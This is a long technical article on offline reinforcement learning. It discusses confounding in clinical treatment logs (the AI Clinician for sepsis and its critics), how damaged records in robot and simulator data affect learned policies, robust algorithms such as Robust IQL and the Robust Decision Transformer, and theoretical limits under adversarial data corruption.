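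Learning from the log would be justified if the recorded state included every factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. That is, among patients with the same recorded state, the choice of treatment must be independent of how each patient would fare with and without it. Each treatment must also occur often enough in each state, which is the coverage problem again. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that work on offline evaluation and learning commonly assumes no unmeasured confounders. Methods that relax this assumption exist, but most evaluate a given policy rather than find a better one.

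In the drug example, recording severity would be enough. So would deciding by coin toss who gets the drug, because severity could then no longer influence the choice. A log produced by a program meets the assumption if it stores everything the program used to choose its actions. The assumption is harder to verify for human demonstrators, because someone who steers a robot arm while standing beside it may react to an object that the robot's cameras do not capture. The log alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, since a harmful drug given at random could produce the same 58% and 72%.

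### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician is the best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) as a guide to treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers divided the records into four-hour periods, sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states and grouped the doses into 25 actions. They set the reward at 100 for survival and −100 for death.

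The researchers developed the policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in the MIMIC-III database and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's advice. However, no patient had been treated on that advice, so the estimated value and the mortality result both depend on how well the records captured the doctors' reasons.

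The estimate used importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy was than the doctors to take the same actions:

weight = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Here β is the doctors' policy, and Π multiplies the ratios over all the steps. If the new policy would never have given a recorded treatment, the episode gets a weight of zero.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored better than the doctors by this measure. They argued that the estimate ignores hard cases in which the AI departs from the doctors, while every death still counts against the doctors. The learner may also associate treatment with death, because the sickest patients get the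 most treatment. When Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method using 5,366 patients, their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-treatment estimate discards everyone who received a drug and so covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias would have made the AI Clinician mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. Komorowski and colleagues also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single patient as an example. They added that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere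 near ready to direct treatment.

Given the reply, the rebuilt model is weak evidence about the original, and a simple preference for untreated patients is unlikely to have driven the recommendations. The reply does not show that the 750 states contain everything the doctors acted on, and a confounder could just as easily make more treatment look better than it is.

The four-hour periods can hide a cause. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one period. The summary might show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, but not the collapse that prompted the dose. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall performance and stability from steps of one or two hours. Shorter steps only partly solve the problem, because any fixed schedule changes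 when decisions appear to happen. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that policies trained on such schedules can adapt poorly to irregular timing, and that evaluation on similarly processed records cannot detect this weakness.

### What newer clinical studies have found

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) studies a confounder that the AI Clinician's critics had not singled out. When doctors move a dying patient to comfort care, they often withdraw vasopressors. The paper's MIMIC-III records contain no label for this decision, so the training data show very sick patients getting less treatment without the reason.

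One study compared an imitation model, which received the doctors' earlier doses as input, with a reinforcement learner that did not. It then tested both on patient records in which lactate, a blood marker of worsening shock, was raised and the other measurements were left unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. The reinforcement learner increased treatment by about 10%, but the imitation model cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels before partly reversing the cut. The imitation model had done better on standard tests. Its error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the reinforcement learner, and its estimated value was slightly higher.

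The experiment is better evidence of a dangerous response than of its cause. Ren and Liao had no comfort-care labels, so they could not confirm where the pattern came from. Their two models also differed in training method as well as inputs. A model that sees earlier doses can also learn to copy them, as driving policies have copied earlier actions.

A confounder can also enter through the reward. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs on data from 44,894 stroke patients, looking for better ways to use drugs that prevent blood clots. One reward, which penalised early neurological decline, made the learned policy look better than the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. The low p-value made chance an unlikely explanation but did not rule out confounding, and the reward partly measured how ill patients were before treatment. Adjusting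 for this in one analysis removed 75–90% of the apparent gain, and the remainder was less than 6% of the smallest clinically important difference.

The most prominent positive result concerns when to add vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, in septic shock. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary, the learned rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. The adjustment cannot account for differences missing from the records.

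The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so they do not refute it, but they are a reason to run a trial of it. Lesnick did not think the study justified changing practice. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah likewise cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians do.

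New trials can gather the missing evidence if they are designed to do so. Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a registry entry, describes a plan to run the system in two British hospital trusts without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. This would reveal where the system and the doctors disagree, but not how patients would have fared on the system's advice. The entry for another study, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, excludes patients who are not receiving full active care, so its staff must establish whether each patient is receiving it, a fact missing from Ren and Liao's data. Evidence from randomised trials is still limited. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, a review of such trials by Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), describes the clinical impact of these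 systems as uncertain because most studies develop models and do not test them on new patients.

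## How damaged records change what is learned

In BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot-arm demonstrations, the action for the first time step of every demonstration was wrongly recorded as all zeros, a command to stay still. *OpenVLA* (2024), which presents an open vision-language-action model of the same name, reports that a policy trained on the original data often predicted all-zero actions and froze during tests.

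The fault probably did more harm because it came at the start of each demonstration. If a demonstration has 50 records, the faulty one is only 2% of the data, but every test begins in a situation like the one it records. The policy outputs zeros, so the arms stay where they are, the next camera image looks the same, and the policy outputs zeros again. The arms may really have been still at that moment, which would make the records accurate but useless as examples, and cloning would still copy them.

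The OpenVLA team dropped the first record of every demonstration before training, which prevented the freezing in most cases. They could not do the same for RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters that had already been trained on the faulty data. Instead, they used its second-most-likely action at every step, as RT-2-X's developers had done, because the most likely action was often all zeros. Switching to the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked less well, perhaps because the extra query made the arm pause.

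With this workaround, RT-2-X succeeded in 50.6% of 170 trials on the type of robot used for BridgeData V2, compared with 70.6% for OpenVLA. The gap was much smaller on a different robot, where RT-2-X scored 78.3% and OpenVLA 85.0%. The OpenVLA team attribute part of the larger gap to their data cleaning. The two models also differ in their vision networks and in how much robot data they trained on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning.

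### What an error in each part does

The effect of a false value depends on which part of the record it is in and on how the policy learns.

| Damaged part | Behaviour cloning | Value learning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Learns the action for a situation that did not occur | Assigns the outcome to the wrong situation |
| Action | Copies an action that nobody took | Credits the outcome to an action that nobody took |
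| Reward | No effect | Learns from a target that is wrong by the size of the error |
| Next state | No effect | Learns from the value of a situation that did not follow |

A cloned policy that minimises squared error learns roughly the average of the actions logged in similar states, so action errors that are equally likely in either direction can cancel out as the number of records grows. Errors that all point the same way, like the zeros in BridgeData V2, do not cancel.

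A single extreme action can also affect how the policy represents every other action. OpenVLA divides each dimension of an action into 256 intervals and predicts one of them. The earlier model RT-2 spread the intervals between the smallest and largest values in the data. If the true commands lay between −1 and 1 but one record contained a false value of 100, each interval would be about 0.4 wide, and all the true commands would fall into the lowest six. OpenVLA avoids this by spreading the intervals between the 1st and 99th percentiles.

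A few false rewards can reverse the choice of a learner that compares averages. In the two-action log, changing 11 of the 60 successes for right into failures alters 1.1% of the records and lowers the success rate for right to 49%, so the learner chooses left. If nothing keeps rewards between 0 and 1, one false record is enough. Storing a single success for right as −30 lowers the average for right from 0.60 to 0.29.

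### How a false next state spreads

In tasks with several steps, value learning moves the estimate for each record towards a target:

target = r + γV(s′)

Here V(s′) is the current estimate of the return from the next state. Because the target depends on this estimate, an error in one record can affect the estimates for states whose own records are correct.

Suppose a robot carries a cup through positions A, B, C and D and earns a reward of 1 when it shelves the cup from D. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 1 for D, 0.9 for C, 0.81 for B and 0.73 for A. The log has one record for each position, but the record for C wrongly lists the next state as "cup on the floor", which is worth 0. Starting from the correct values, repeated updates produce the following estimates.

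| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| After one update | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| After two updates | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After three updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a slower route from A were worth 0.5, the learner would now choose it, even though the records for A and B are correct. A cloned policy would still carry the cup along the demonstrated route.

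Correct records of the same step dilute the error. With nine correct records and one false one at C, the value of A falls only from 0.73 to 0.66. But in robotics the exact same state almost never recurs, so dilution depends on the network generalizing across similar states. When γ is high, the error shrinks slowly as it spreads back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, it still has 37% of its original size 100 steps earlier.

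A false next state can also create a loop. If the record for D falsely gives D itself as the next state, the robot appears able to shelve the same cup again and again. The estimate for D rises from 1 to 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10. With γ = 0.99 it would approach 100.

Yang and colleagues suspect that errors accumulating through these updates explain why the scores of several algorithms fell during training on damaged data.

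The way a log is stored affects how many records an error damages. If each record has its own copy of the next state, that copy can be wrong while the following record is correct. If the log stores whole episodes, each state appears only once, so an error in it affects both the record that leads to the state and the record that starts from it. For policies that take a target return as an input, a reward that is 30 too high at step 80 raises the return assigned to that step and every earlier one.

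### Damaging one part at a time

Yang and colleagues measured these effects by damaging one part of the record at a time in the medium-replay logs for the simulated halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper. They picked 30% of the records at random. For states, actions and next states, they added random noise to every dimension, up to one standard deviation in either direction. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because offline algorithms tend to withstand smaller random errors in rewards. They then tested each policy in an undamaged simulator.

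EDAC and MSG are pessimistic methods that train an ensemble of value networks and lower an action's estimated value when the networks' estimates differ. IQL (implicit Q-learning) copies logged actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated values. Yang and colleagues developed Robust IQL, a version of IQL, in response to their results. The table gives scores averaged over the three simulated robots, on the scale where 100 matches an expert.

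| Damaged part | Cloning | EDAC | MSG | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

Training on damaged data instead of clean data lowered EDAC's score by 68.5% on average and MSG's by 61.5%. But EDAC had the highest average score of all the methods when only the actions were damaged. In a further test on walker2d, damaging just 10% of the states, rewards or next states badly hurt both methods' performance.

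Cloning lost only 0.4% on average, but that figure overstates its robustness. Cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so the half of the tests that damaged those could not affect it. In the other half, damaged states lowered its score by about 10% and damaged actions happened to raise it by about 8%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Its scores were also low even without damage, because medium-replay logs contain much mediocre behaviour. When half of the log came from an expert, cloning averaged 69.3 across the same kinds of damage, compared with 81.5 for IQL and 19.4 for EDAC.

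Yang and colleagues also tested deliberate damage. They reversed the sign of the rewards, and they used a value network trained on clean data to find the changes to states, actions and next states that most lowered the estimated value. These changes were no larger than the random noise, but cloning's average score with damaged actions fell to 11.6, about half its score on clean data. Cloning's tolerance of random errors in the actions therefore depends on those errors cancelling out.

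Yang and colleagues describe IQL as resilient to damage in every part of a record except the next state. The average scores support this for actions and rewards. But with damaged states, IQL scored only about half as much as with damaged actions, though it still beat the other existing methods in the table.

### Why weighted copying limits the harm

IQL learns values but does not let the policy search freely for the action with the highest one. The policy maximises

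Σᵢ exp(β A(sᵢ, aᵢ)) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where A is the advantage, the estimated value of the logged action minus the estimated value of the state. With β = 0 this is ordinary cloning. Yang and colleagues set β to 3.

In the two-action log, the estimated values are 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, so weighted copying gives each record of right exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35 times the weight of a record of left. The resulting policy goes right about 13% of the time. If the reward for one successful move right is wrongly recorded as −30, the estimated value of right falls to 0.29 and the policy goes right about 6% of the time. The same error makes a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward switch from always going right to always going left. Weighted copying limits the harm because the estimated values have only a modest influence on its policy, but this also means it gains little from correct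 values in this log.

Yang and colleagues then checked which part of IQL was responsible. They kept its method of learning values but trained the policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value. With 10% of each part of the record damaged, this version's scores on hopper and walker2d fell almost to zero, well below those of cloning. Removing IQL's method of learning values did less harm. They also prove a bound on the harm to weighted copying, but the bound assumes the learner has already found the correct value function.

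### Extreme targets and Robust IQL

False next states were the main weakness of IQL. On hopper, it scored 1.3 with damaged next states and 69.7 with damaged rewards. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the targets r + γV(s′). They sampled 2,048 targets after training and measured their kurtosis:

κ = [Σᵢ (Xᵢ − X̄)⁴ / N] / [Σᵢ (Xᵢ − X̄)² / N]²

Damaged rewards barely changed the distribution of the targets, but damaged next states made it heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, is high when a few values lie very far from the mean. Policies generally scored lower as the kurtosis of the targets rose. One plausible reason is that adding noise to every joint position and speed separately produces combinations that no real movement passes through. A value network has no training data for such states,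 so its estimates there can be far off.

Extreme targets do so much damage because IQL minimises the squared error, which gives large errors a disproportionate influence. Robust IQL replaces it with the Huber loss:

ℓ(x) = x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Here *x* is the difference between the target and the estimate, and δ is the error size at which the loss changes from a curve to a straight line. Beyond δ, a larger error has no more influence on the estimate. If nine targets for the same action are 10 and one false target is −990, minimising the squared error gives their mean, −90, while minimising the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives about 9.9.

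In this formula, a smaller δ makes the loss closer to a straight line. The paper's discussion of its settings describes the opposite effect, so anyone reusing the published values should check them against the code.

Robust IQL also changes how the learner combines several value estimates. Ordinary IQL trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. This usually helps because the networks disagree more about damaged records, and using the lower estimate reduces the influence of those records. When next states are damaged, however, an extremely low estimate enters the next target and lowers later estimates, so the values can become more and more negative.

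Robust IQL trains three or five networks and uses a chosen quantile of their estimates. With five networks and a quantile of 0.25, it uses the second-lowest estimate. If the estimates are −400, 48, 50, 51 and 53, the result is 48, while the minimum would be −400. Using a low quantile penalizes records inside the log, which ordinary pessimism does not do.

The remaining change in Robust IQL is to normalise each dimension of the state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that features measured in large units do not dominate. Earlier work had found little benefit from normalisation on clean data, but it helped IQL in most tests with damaged data.

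Together, the changes raised the average score from 43.6 to 60.0 with random damage and from 33.1 to 56.2 with deliberately harmful damage. Most of the gain with random damage came from cases where next states were damaged. The average score in those cases rose from 18.6 to 57.6, and the hopper score rose from 1.3 to 51.5. Training took only about 6% longer. When Yang and colleagues damaged all four parts of the record and removed one change at a time, removing the Huber loss reduced performance most.

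These scores are probably better than a user could expect in practice. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings and chose different ones for different robots and kinds of damage. Someone who does not know which part of a log is damaged could not choose settings this way. Damage to states also remains difficult to handle, with an average score of only 39.4. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch such damage creates between the states in the training data and those the policy encounters in use.

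### Learning from sequences

A false next state harms learning by corrupting the value target, so one alternative is to use a method without value targets, such as the decision transformer, which predicts each action from a sequence of recent states, actions and target returns. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the unmodified decision transformer withstood damaged data well, especially when the log was small. They then added three protections to create the Robust Decision Transformer.

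During training, the model randomly switches off some of the features it computes from each input, so it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. It also gives less weight to records whose actions or rewards it predicts badly:

weight = exp(−β × error²)

With β = 1, an error of 0.1 leaves the weight at 0.99, but an error of 2 reduces it to 0.02. Finally, when the error for an action or reward is far above the usual level, the model permanently replaces the stored value with its own prediction.

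Xu and colleagues tested the Robust Decision Transformer on simulated walking, kitchen tasks and a robot hand. They kept only 10% of the walking episodes and 1% of the hand episodes; the kitchen logs were already small. With random damage to 30% of the states, actions or rewards, the Robust Decision Transformer scored 57.8 on average, compared with 45.1 for the ordinary decision transformer, 31.1 for cloning and 29.3 for Robust IQL. With deliberately harmful damage to the actions, the Robust Decision Transformer scored 45.3 and the ordinary one 22.1.

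How the decision transformer compares with Robust IQL depends on the size of the log. On full medium-replay logs with random damage, Yang and colleagues found that Robust IQL averaged 60.0 and the ordinary decision transformer 46.0. The decision transformer did better only when the states were damaged, averaging 51 to Robust IQL's 39. Yang and colleagues suggest that seeing several earlier steps helps the decision transformer, because a single false state then matters less.

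The Robust Decision Transformer does not correct damaged states. Xu and colleagues chose not to predict them because states usually have many dimensions. The way it treats large errors also puts rare but good actions at risk. In the two-action log, a model that has learned to predict left would make a large error on each of the 100 records of right. The method could then give those records less weight or even overwrite them, although they are accurate and show the better action. The target return might help the model tell these records apart, but only slightly, since both actions often succeed.

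### Weighting by uncertainty

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, a method for learning from logs in which several parts of the records are damaged at once. TRACER uses the logged states, actions and rewards as evidence to estimate a distribution of possible returns for each action. It then measures the distribution's entropy, which is higher when the possible returns are more spread out, and gives records with high entropy less weight in part of its training.

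When only one part of the record was damaged at random, TRACER barely improved on Robust IQL, averaging 61.1 compared with 60.0. It helped more when all four parts were damaged, averaging 24.5 across random and deliberately harmful damage, compared with 20.3 for Robust IQL and 16.0 for cloning, though even the best of these policies performed poorly.

The team also tested whether entropy separates damaged records from clean ones. They repeatedly drew 32 records of each kind and compared the average entropy of the two groups. The damaged group had the higher average more often as training went on, though with large fluctuations. This supports using entropy to shift weight between groups of records, but it is weaker evidence that entropy can identify an individual damaged record, because averaging over 32 records hides how much the two kinds overlap.

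### Changing the optimiser

Sharpness-aware minimisation leaves the data and the loss alone and changes how the network's weights are updated. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suspect that damaged data lead training towards weights at which a small change would sharply increase the loss. At each step, the method first moves the weights θ a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss L fastest:

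θ′ = θ + ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

Sharpness-aware minimization computes the gradient at slightly altered weights, θ′, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little, but each update needs two gradient calculations. Xu and Chen apply the method only to the network that estimates the value of a state, because applying it to the policy or the action values alone lowered scores in their preliminary tests.

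| Damage | IQL | IQL with the new optimiser | Robust IQL | Robust IQL with the new optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Deliberately harmful | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all 12 combinations of robot and damage. Robust IQL got worse in four of them, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on hopper, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent for both methods. They ran each test with only three random seeds, and some results varied widely, so the small average gain for Robust IQL with harmful damage is weak evidence.

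When Xu and Chen damaged data at random and used the usual optimiser, Robust IQL did no better than ordinary IQL. This fits the earlier results, in which Robust IQL gained most when next states were damaged. Xu and Chen damaged either states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards, and left the stored next states intact.

### Random actions or false records?

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes DriftQL, a policy that generates several candidate actions for each state. Training pulls every candidate towards the logged action and pushes the candidates apart so that they do not all become the same action. A value estimate also pulls them towards actions with higher expected returns.

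DriftQL was tested on two simulated tasks, moving a cube with a robot arm and steering a four-legged robot through a maze, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions in the training data replaced by random ones. It had the highest success rate on the cube task at every level. In the maze, an existing method called ReBRAC did better at 20% and 30%, and DriftQL had the highest success rate only at 40%.

These tests may not involve damaged records. Houssaini and colleagues inserted the random actions by changing the rule that collected the data. If the simulated robot carried out those actions, each record correctly pairs an action with its result. The log then contains worse behaviour but no false information, and a value learner can use the random actions to learn what does not work. If instead someone overwrites an action after the robot has moved, the record pairs the result with an action the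 robot never took. Good results with random actions that the robot carried out are therefore not evidence that a learner can handle overwritten ones.

### Artificial noise and real faults

Apart from BridgeData V2, all the evidence on damage in this section comes from simulators, and most of it uses artificial noise that affects each record independently. This allows a fair comparison of the parts of a record. Yang and colleagues argue that independent errors can also occur in practice, for example when computer memory fails or an intruder alters the data after it is loaded. But many faults in robot data, such as bad calibration and misaligned timestamps, repeat from record to record.

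Repeated faults could defeat several of these protections, which depend on damaged records standing out from the rest. The zeros in BridgeData V2 appeared at the start of every demonstration, so a network could learn to predict them almost perfectly. The Robust Decision Transformer's rule would then give those records nearly full weight, because their prediction errors would be small. An ensemble of value networks trained on the same zeros would probably give similar estimates for them. None of the teams tested their methods on this fault.

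## How much damage no algorithm can undo

Better methods reduce the harm from damaged records but cannot always remove it. To find the limit, theorists assume worst-case damage and ask how well any algorithm could still do. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models an adversary who inspects a log of N accurate records and replaces up to εN of them with any states, actions, rewards and next states. The learner receives the altered log without knowing which records are false.

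Statisticians call a set of assumptions like this a contamination model. Some are milder, such as Huber's classic version, in which the adversary can only add false records and must choose them without seeing the accurate ones (*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, 2024). The adversary stands for the most harmful damage of a given size, so a guarantee against it also covers accidents of that size.

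### Twenty false records

Suppose 20 successes in the two-action log are changed to failures, so that ε is 2%. If the errors are split in proportion to each action's records, 18 affect left and 2 affect right. The success rates drop to 48% for left and 58% for right, so right stays ahead. If all 20 fall on right, its success rate drops to 40%, against 50% for left, and a learner that compares averages wrongly chooses left. Eleven errors, all on right, would lower its rate to 49% and lead to the same choice.

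The placement matters because 20 records are 2% of the log but 20% of the records of right. In general, damage to a share ε of the log can falsify a share ε/p of the records of an action that makes up a share p of the log. The adversary can also reverse the order without changing any accurate record of right. Relabelling 18 failures of left as failures of right puts right at 50.8% and left at 51.0%.

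Methods that limit the influence of extreme values, such as the Huber loss, do not help here. Every reward is 0 or 1, so a false failure looks exactly like a real one.

### Two explanations for the same log

After the damage, the log contains 450 successes in 900 attempts at left and 40 in 100 at right. If up to 2% of the records may be false, at least two explanations fit the log.

| Explanation | True rate for right | Loss from going left | Loss from going right |
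|---|---|---|---|
| Every record is accurate | 40% | None | 10 points |
| 20 successes of right became failures | 60% | 10 points | None |

Both explanations would produce the same records, so no analysis of the log can show which one is true. An algorithm that tosses a coin loses five percentage points on average under either explanation, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller average loss.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains the general principle that contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable if this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 2.04% when ε is 2%. In the example, accurate records show a successful move right 6% of the time if its true success rate is 60%, and 4% of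 the time if it is 40%. The distance is 2%, just under the limit, although the success rates differ by 20 points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) uses the same principle to prove that no algorithm, however much computing it uses, can learn an arbitrary distribution with an error below ε/(1 − ε).

### From two actions to many

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to linear decision problems, in which *d* numbers, called features, describe each pair of a state and an action. Expected rewards and the probabilities of next states are linear functions of these features. A plain table of state-action pairs is a special case with one feature per pair. For episodes of H steps, they prove that every algorithm has some problem on which its policy can fall short of the best return by an amount of the order of

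d · H · ε

The factor *d* comes from the pigeonhole principle. The pairs' shares of the log sum to 1, so at least one of the *d* pairs has a share of 1/d or less. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that pair can falsify a share dε of its records. Choosing in advance how often to record each pair does not help the learner, because some pair will still have a share of 1/d or less.

The proof then sets up two explanations. With 20 pairs, 10,000 records and ε = 1%, dε is 0.2. Under one explanation, a single well-known pair gives a reward 10% of the time and no other pair ever does. Under the other, the rarest pair also gives a reward, 20% of the time. That pair has at most 500 records, so about 100 of them should show a reward, and the adversary can alter exactly 100 records. If the adversary erases those rewards, the log looks as if the rarest pair never gave one. Chance variation sometimes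 produces too many rewards to erase, but Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary can erase them all with a probability of at least a quarter.

The agent loses 0.1 per step if it chooses the wrong one of the two pairs. In the constructed problem, it makes a few moves and then stays where it is, so it repeats the loss at every remaining step, which produces the factor H.

With 100 pairs and ε = 1%, the adversary could replace every record of the rarest pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust learning is impossible in the worst case once *d* reaches 1/ε. By contrast, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes the aim of ordinary robust statistics as an error that depends on ε but not on *d*. A policy learner must estimate many separate averages from one pool of records, and the adversary can choose which average to spoil by changing only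 the rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the error must also grow with *d* in imitation learning, which uses no rewards.

### Why more data does not close the gap

If the two-action log were 1,000 times as large, with the same proportions and the same 2% damage, it would hold 100,000 records of the action "right", 20,000 of them false. The standard error for "right" would fall from about five percentage points to less than 0.2, but the logged success rate would still be 40%. More records reduce random error but not the error from damage, because the number of false records grows in proportion to the log.

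The same pattern appears in what Zhang and colleagues prove their own algorithm can achieve. It estimates values backwards from the last step, using a form of regression that tolerates some false records. With full coverage, its shortfall is at most a constant times

A/√N + (σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ

Here A does not depend on N, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and ξ measures coverage in the direction of feature space that the log covers least. In the tabular case, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the log, which is 0.1 for the two-action log. Only the first term vanishes as the log grows. If ε exceeds ξ, the bound gives no guarantee, because the adversary can then rewrite every log entry for the rarest pair.

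The largest possible ξ is 1/d. If ξ takes this value and the noise is no larger than H, the remaining term is of the order H³dε. It depends on d and ε in the same way as the lower bound but is larger by a factor of H², so the two could differ a hundredfold for episodes of ten steps. These results do not determine where in that range the true limit lies.

Most logs lack full coverage, so Zhang and colleagues add pessimism and compare the result with any policy that the log covers. In the tabular case, their measure κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy would use a pair and the pair's share of the log. For the two-action log, κ is 10 for always going right and about 1.1 for always going left. The part of the guarantee that depends on damage now grows with √(κε). This makes the guarantee much weaker when damage is rare, since √ε is 10% when ε is 1%. The penalty must also include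 ε, so the algorithm must be given ε or a close upper limit on it.

### When nobody knows the damaged share

The original two-action log shows why this knowledge is needed to identify the better action. Its success rates are 60% for right and 50% for left. If the log is accurate, right is better. But if right actually succeeds 40% of the time and 20 of its failures were changed to successes in the log, the log looks the same even though left is better.

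A cautious learner can subtract the largest shift that the damage could have caused, ε/p, from each average. With ε = 2% the scores are

left: 0.50 − 0.02/0.9 ≈ 0.48  right: 0.60 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.40

so it goes left. With ε = 0 it goes right, and the choice switches when ε is about 1.1%. The log does not contain this number. Someone has to supply it from knowledge of how the data were collected and stored.

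Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem by being adaptive. If an algorithm's loss shrinks to zero as clean logs grow, then for every ε up to one half, there is a problem in which damage to a share ε of the log can make the algorithm lose at least half of the highest possible reward. In their example, one action makes up a share ε of the log and appears to succeed every time, while the other succeeds half the time. If the log is clean, the rare action is perfect, so the algorithm must choose it. But the adversary could have falsified every record of that action, which may never succeed. The other action would then be better, and almost all of the log covers it, so good coverage of the right choice does not protect the algorithm.

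Full coverage avoids this impossibility, but only because the guarantee is weaker. Its bound on the loss is proportional to ε/ξ, which allows any loss when the rarest action has a share of only ε.

An agent that can act could also get around this problem by collecting more data. If it tried left and right 500 times each, 20 false records would move either success rate by only four points, too little to hide a difference of ten. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an agent learning online coped with an unknown ε, helped by a policy that explored widely.

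In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study the simpler task of deciding which of two distributions produced some data. They find that the number of records needed can rise by a polynomial factor when the tester knows ε only to within a small fraction of its value instead of exactly. Their result does not concern policies, but it suggests that a rough guess at ε is not always a safe substitute for the exact value.

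### Damage that grows more slowly than the log

A share counts a slightly wrong reward and an absurd one equally. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, add up the sizes of the errors instead. Their total damage, ζ, measures how far the false rewards and next states shift the expected value targets, summed over the log. For a linear problem with *n* episodes and even coverage of all the features, they prove that their algorithm's shortfall is at most of the order

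H · d^(3/2)/√n + d · ζ/n

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the damage term, dζ/n, even if it knows ζ. Their own algorithm needs to know ζ, and they leave the case of an unknown ζ open.

The algorithm gives less weight to a record when the rest of the log offers little information about it. In the two-action log, every record of right would receive the same weight, so the average for right would not change. The lower weight would increase the penalty for uncertainty, making it roughly proportional to ζ divided by the number of records of right. The algorithm therefore penalizes right by a suitable amount but does not recover its true success rate.

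Each false reward adds 1 to ζ, and whether the damage term vanishes depends on how ζ grows with the log. The table shows how many percentage points an adversary could take off the success rate of *right* if *right* always made up a tenth of the log.

| Records in the log | 20 false records | √N false records | 2% false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 20 |
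| 10,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 20 |

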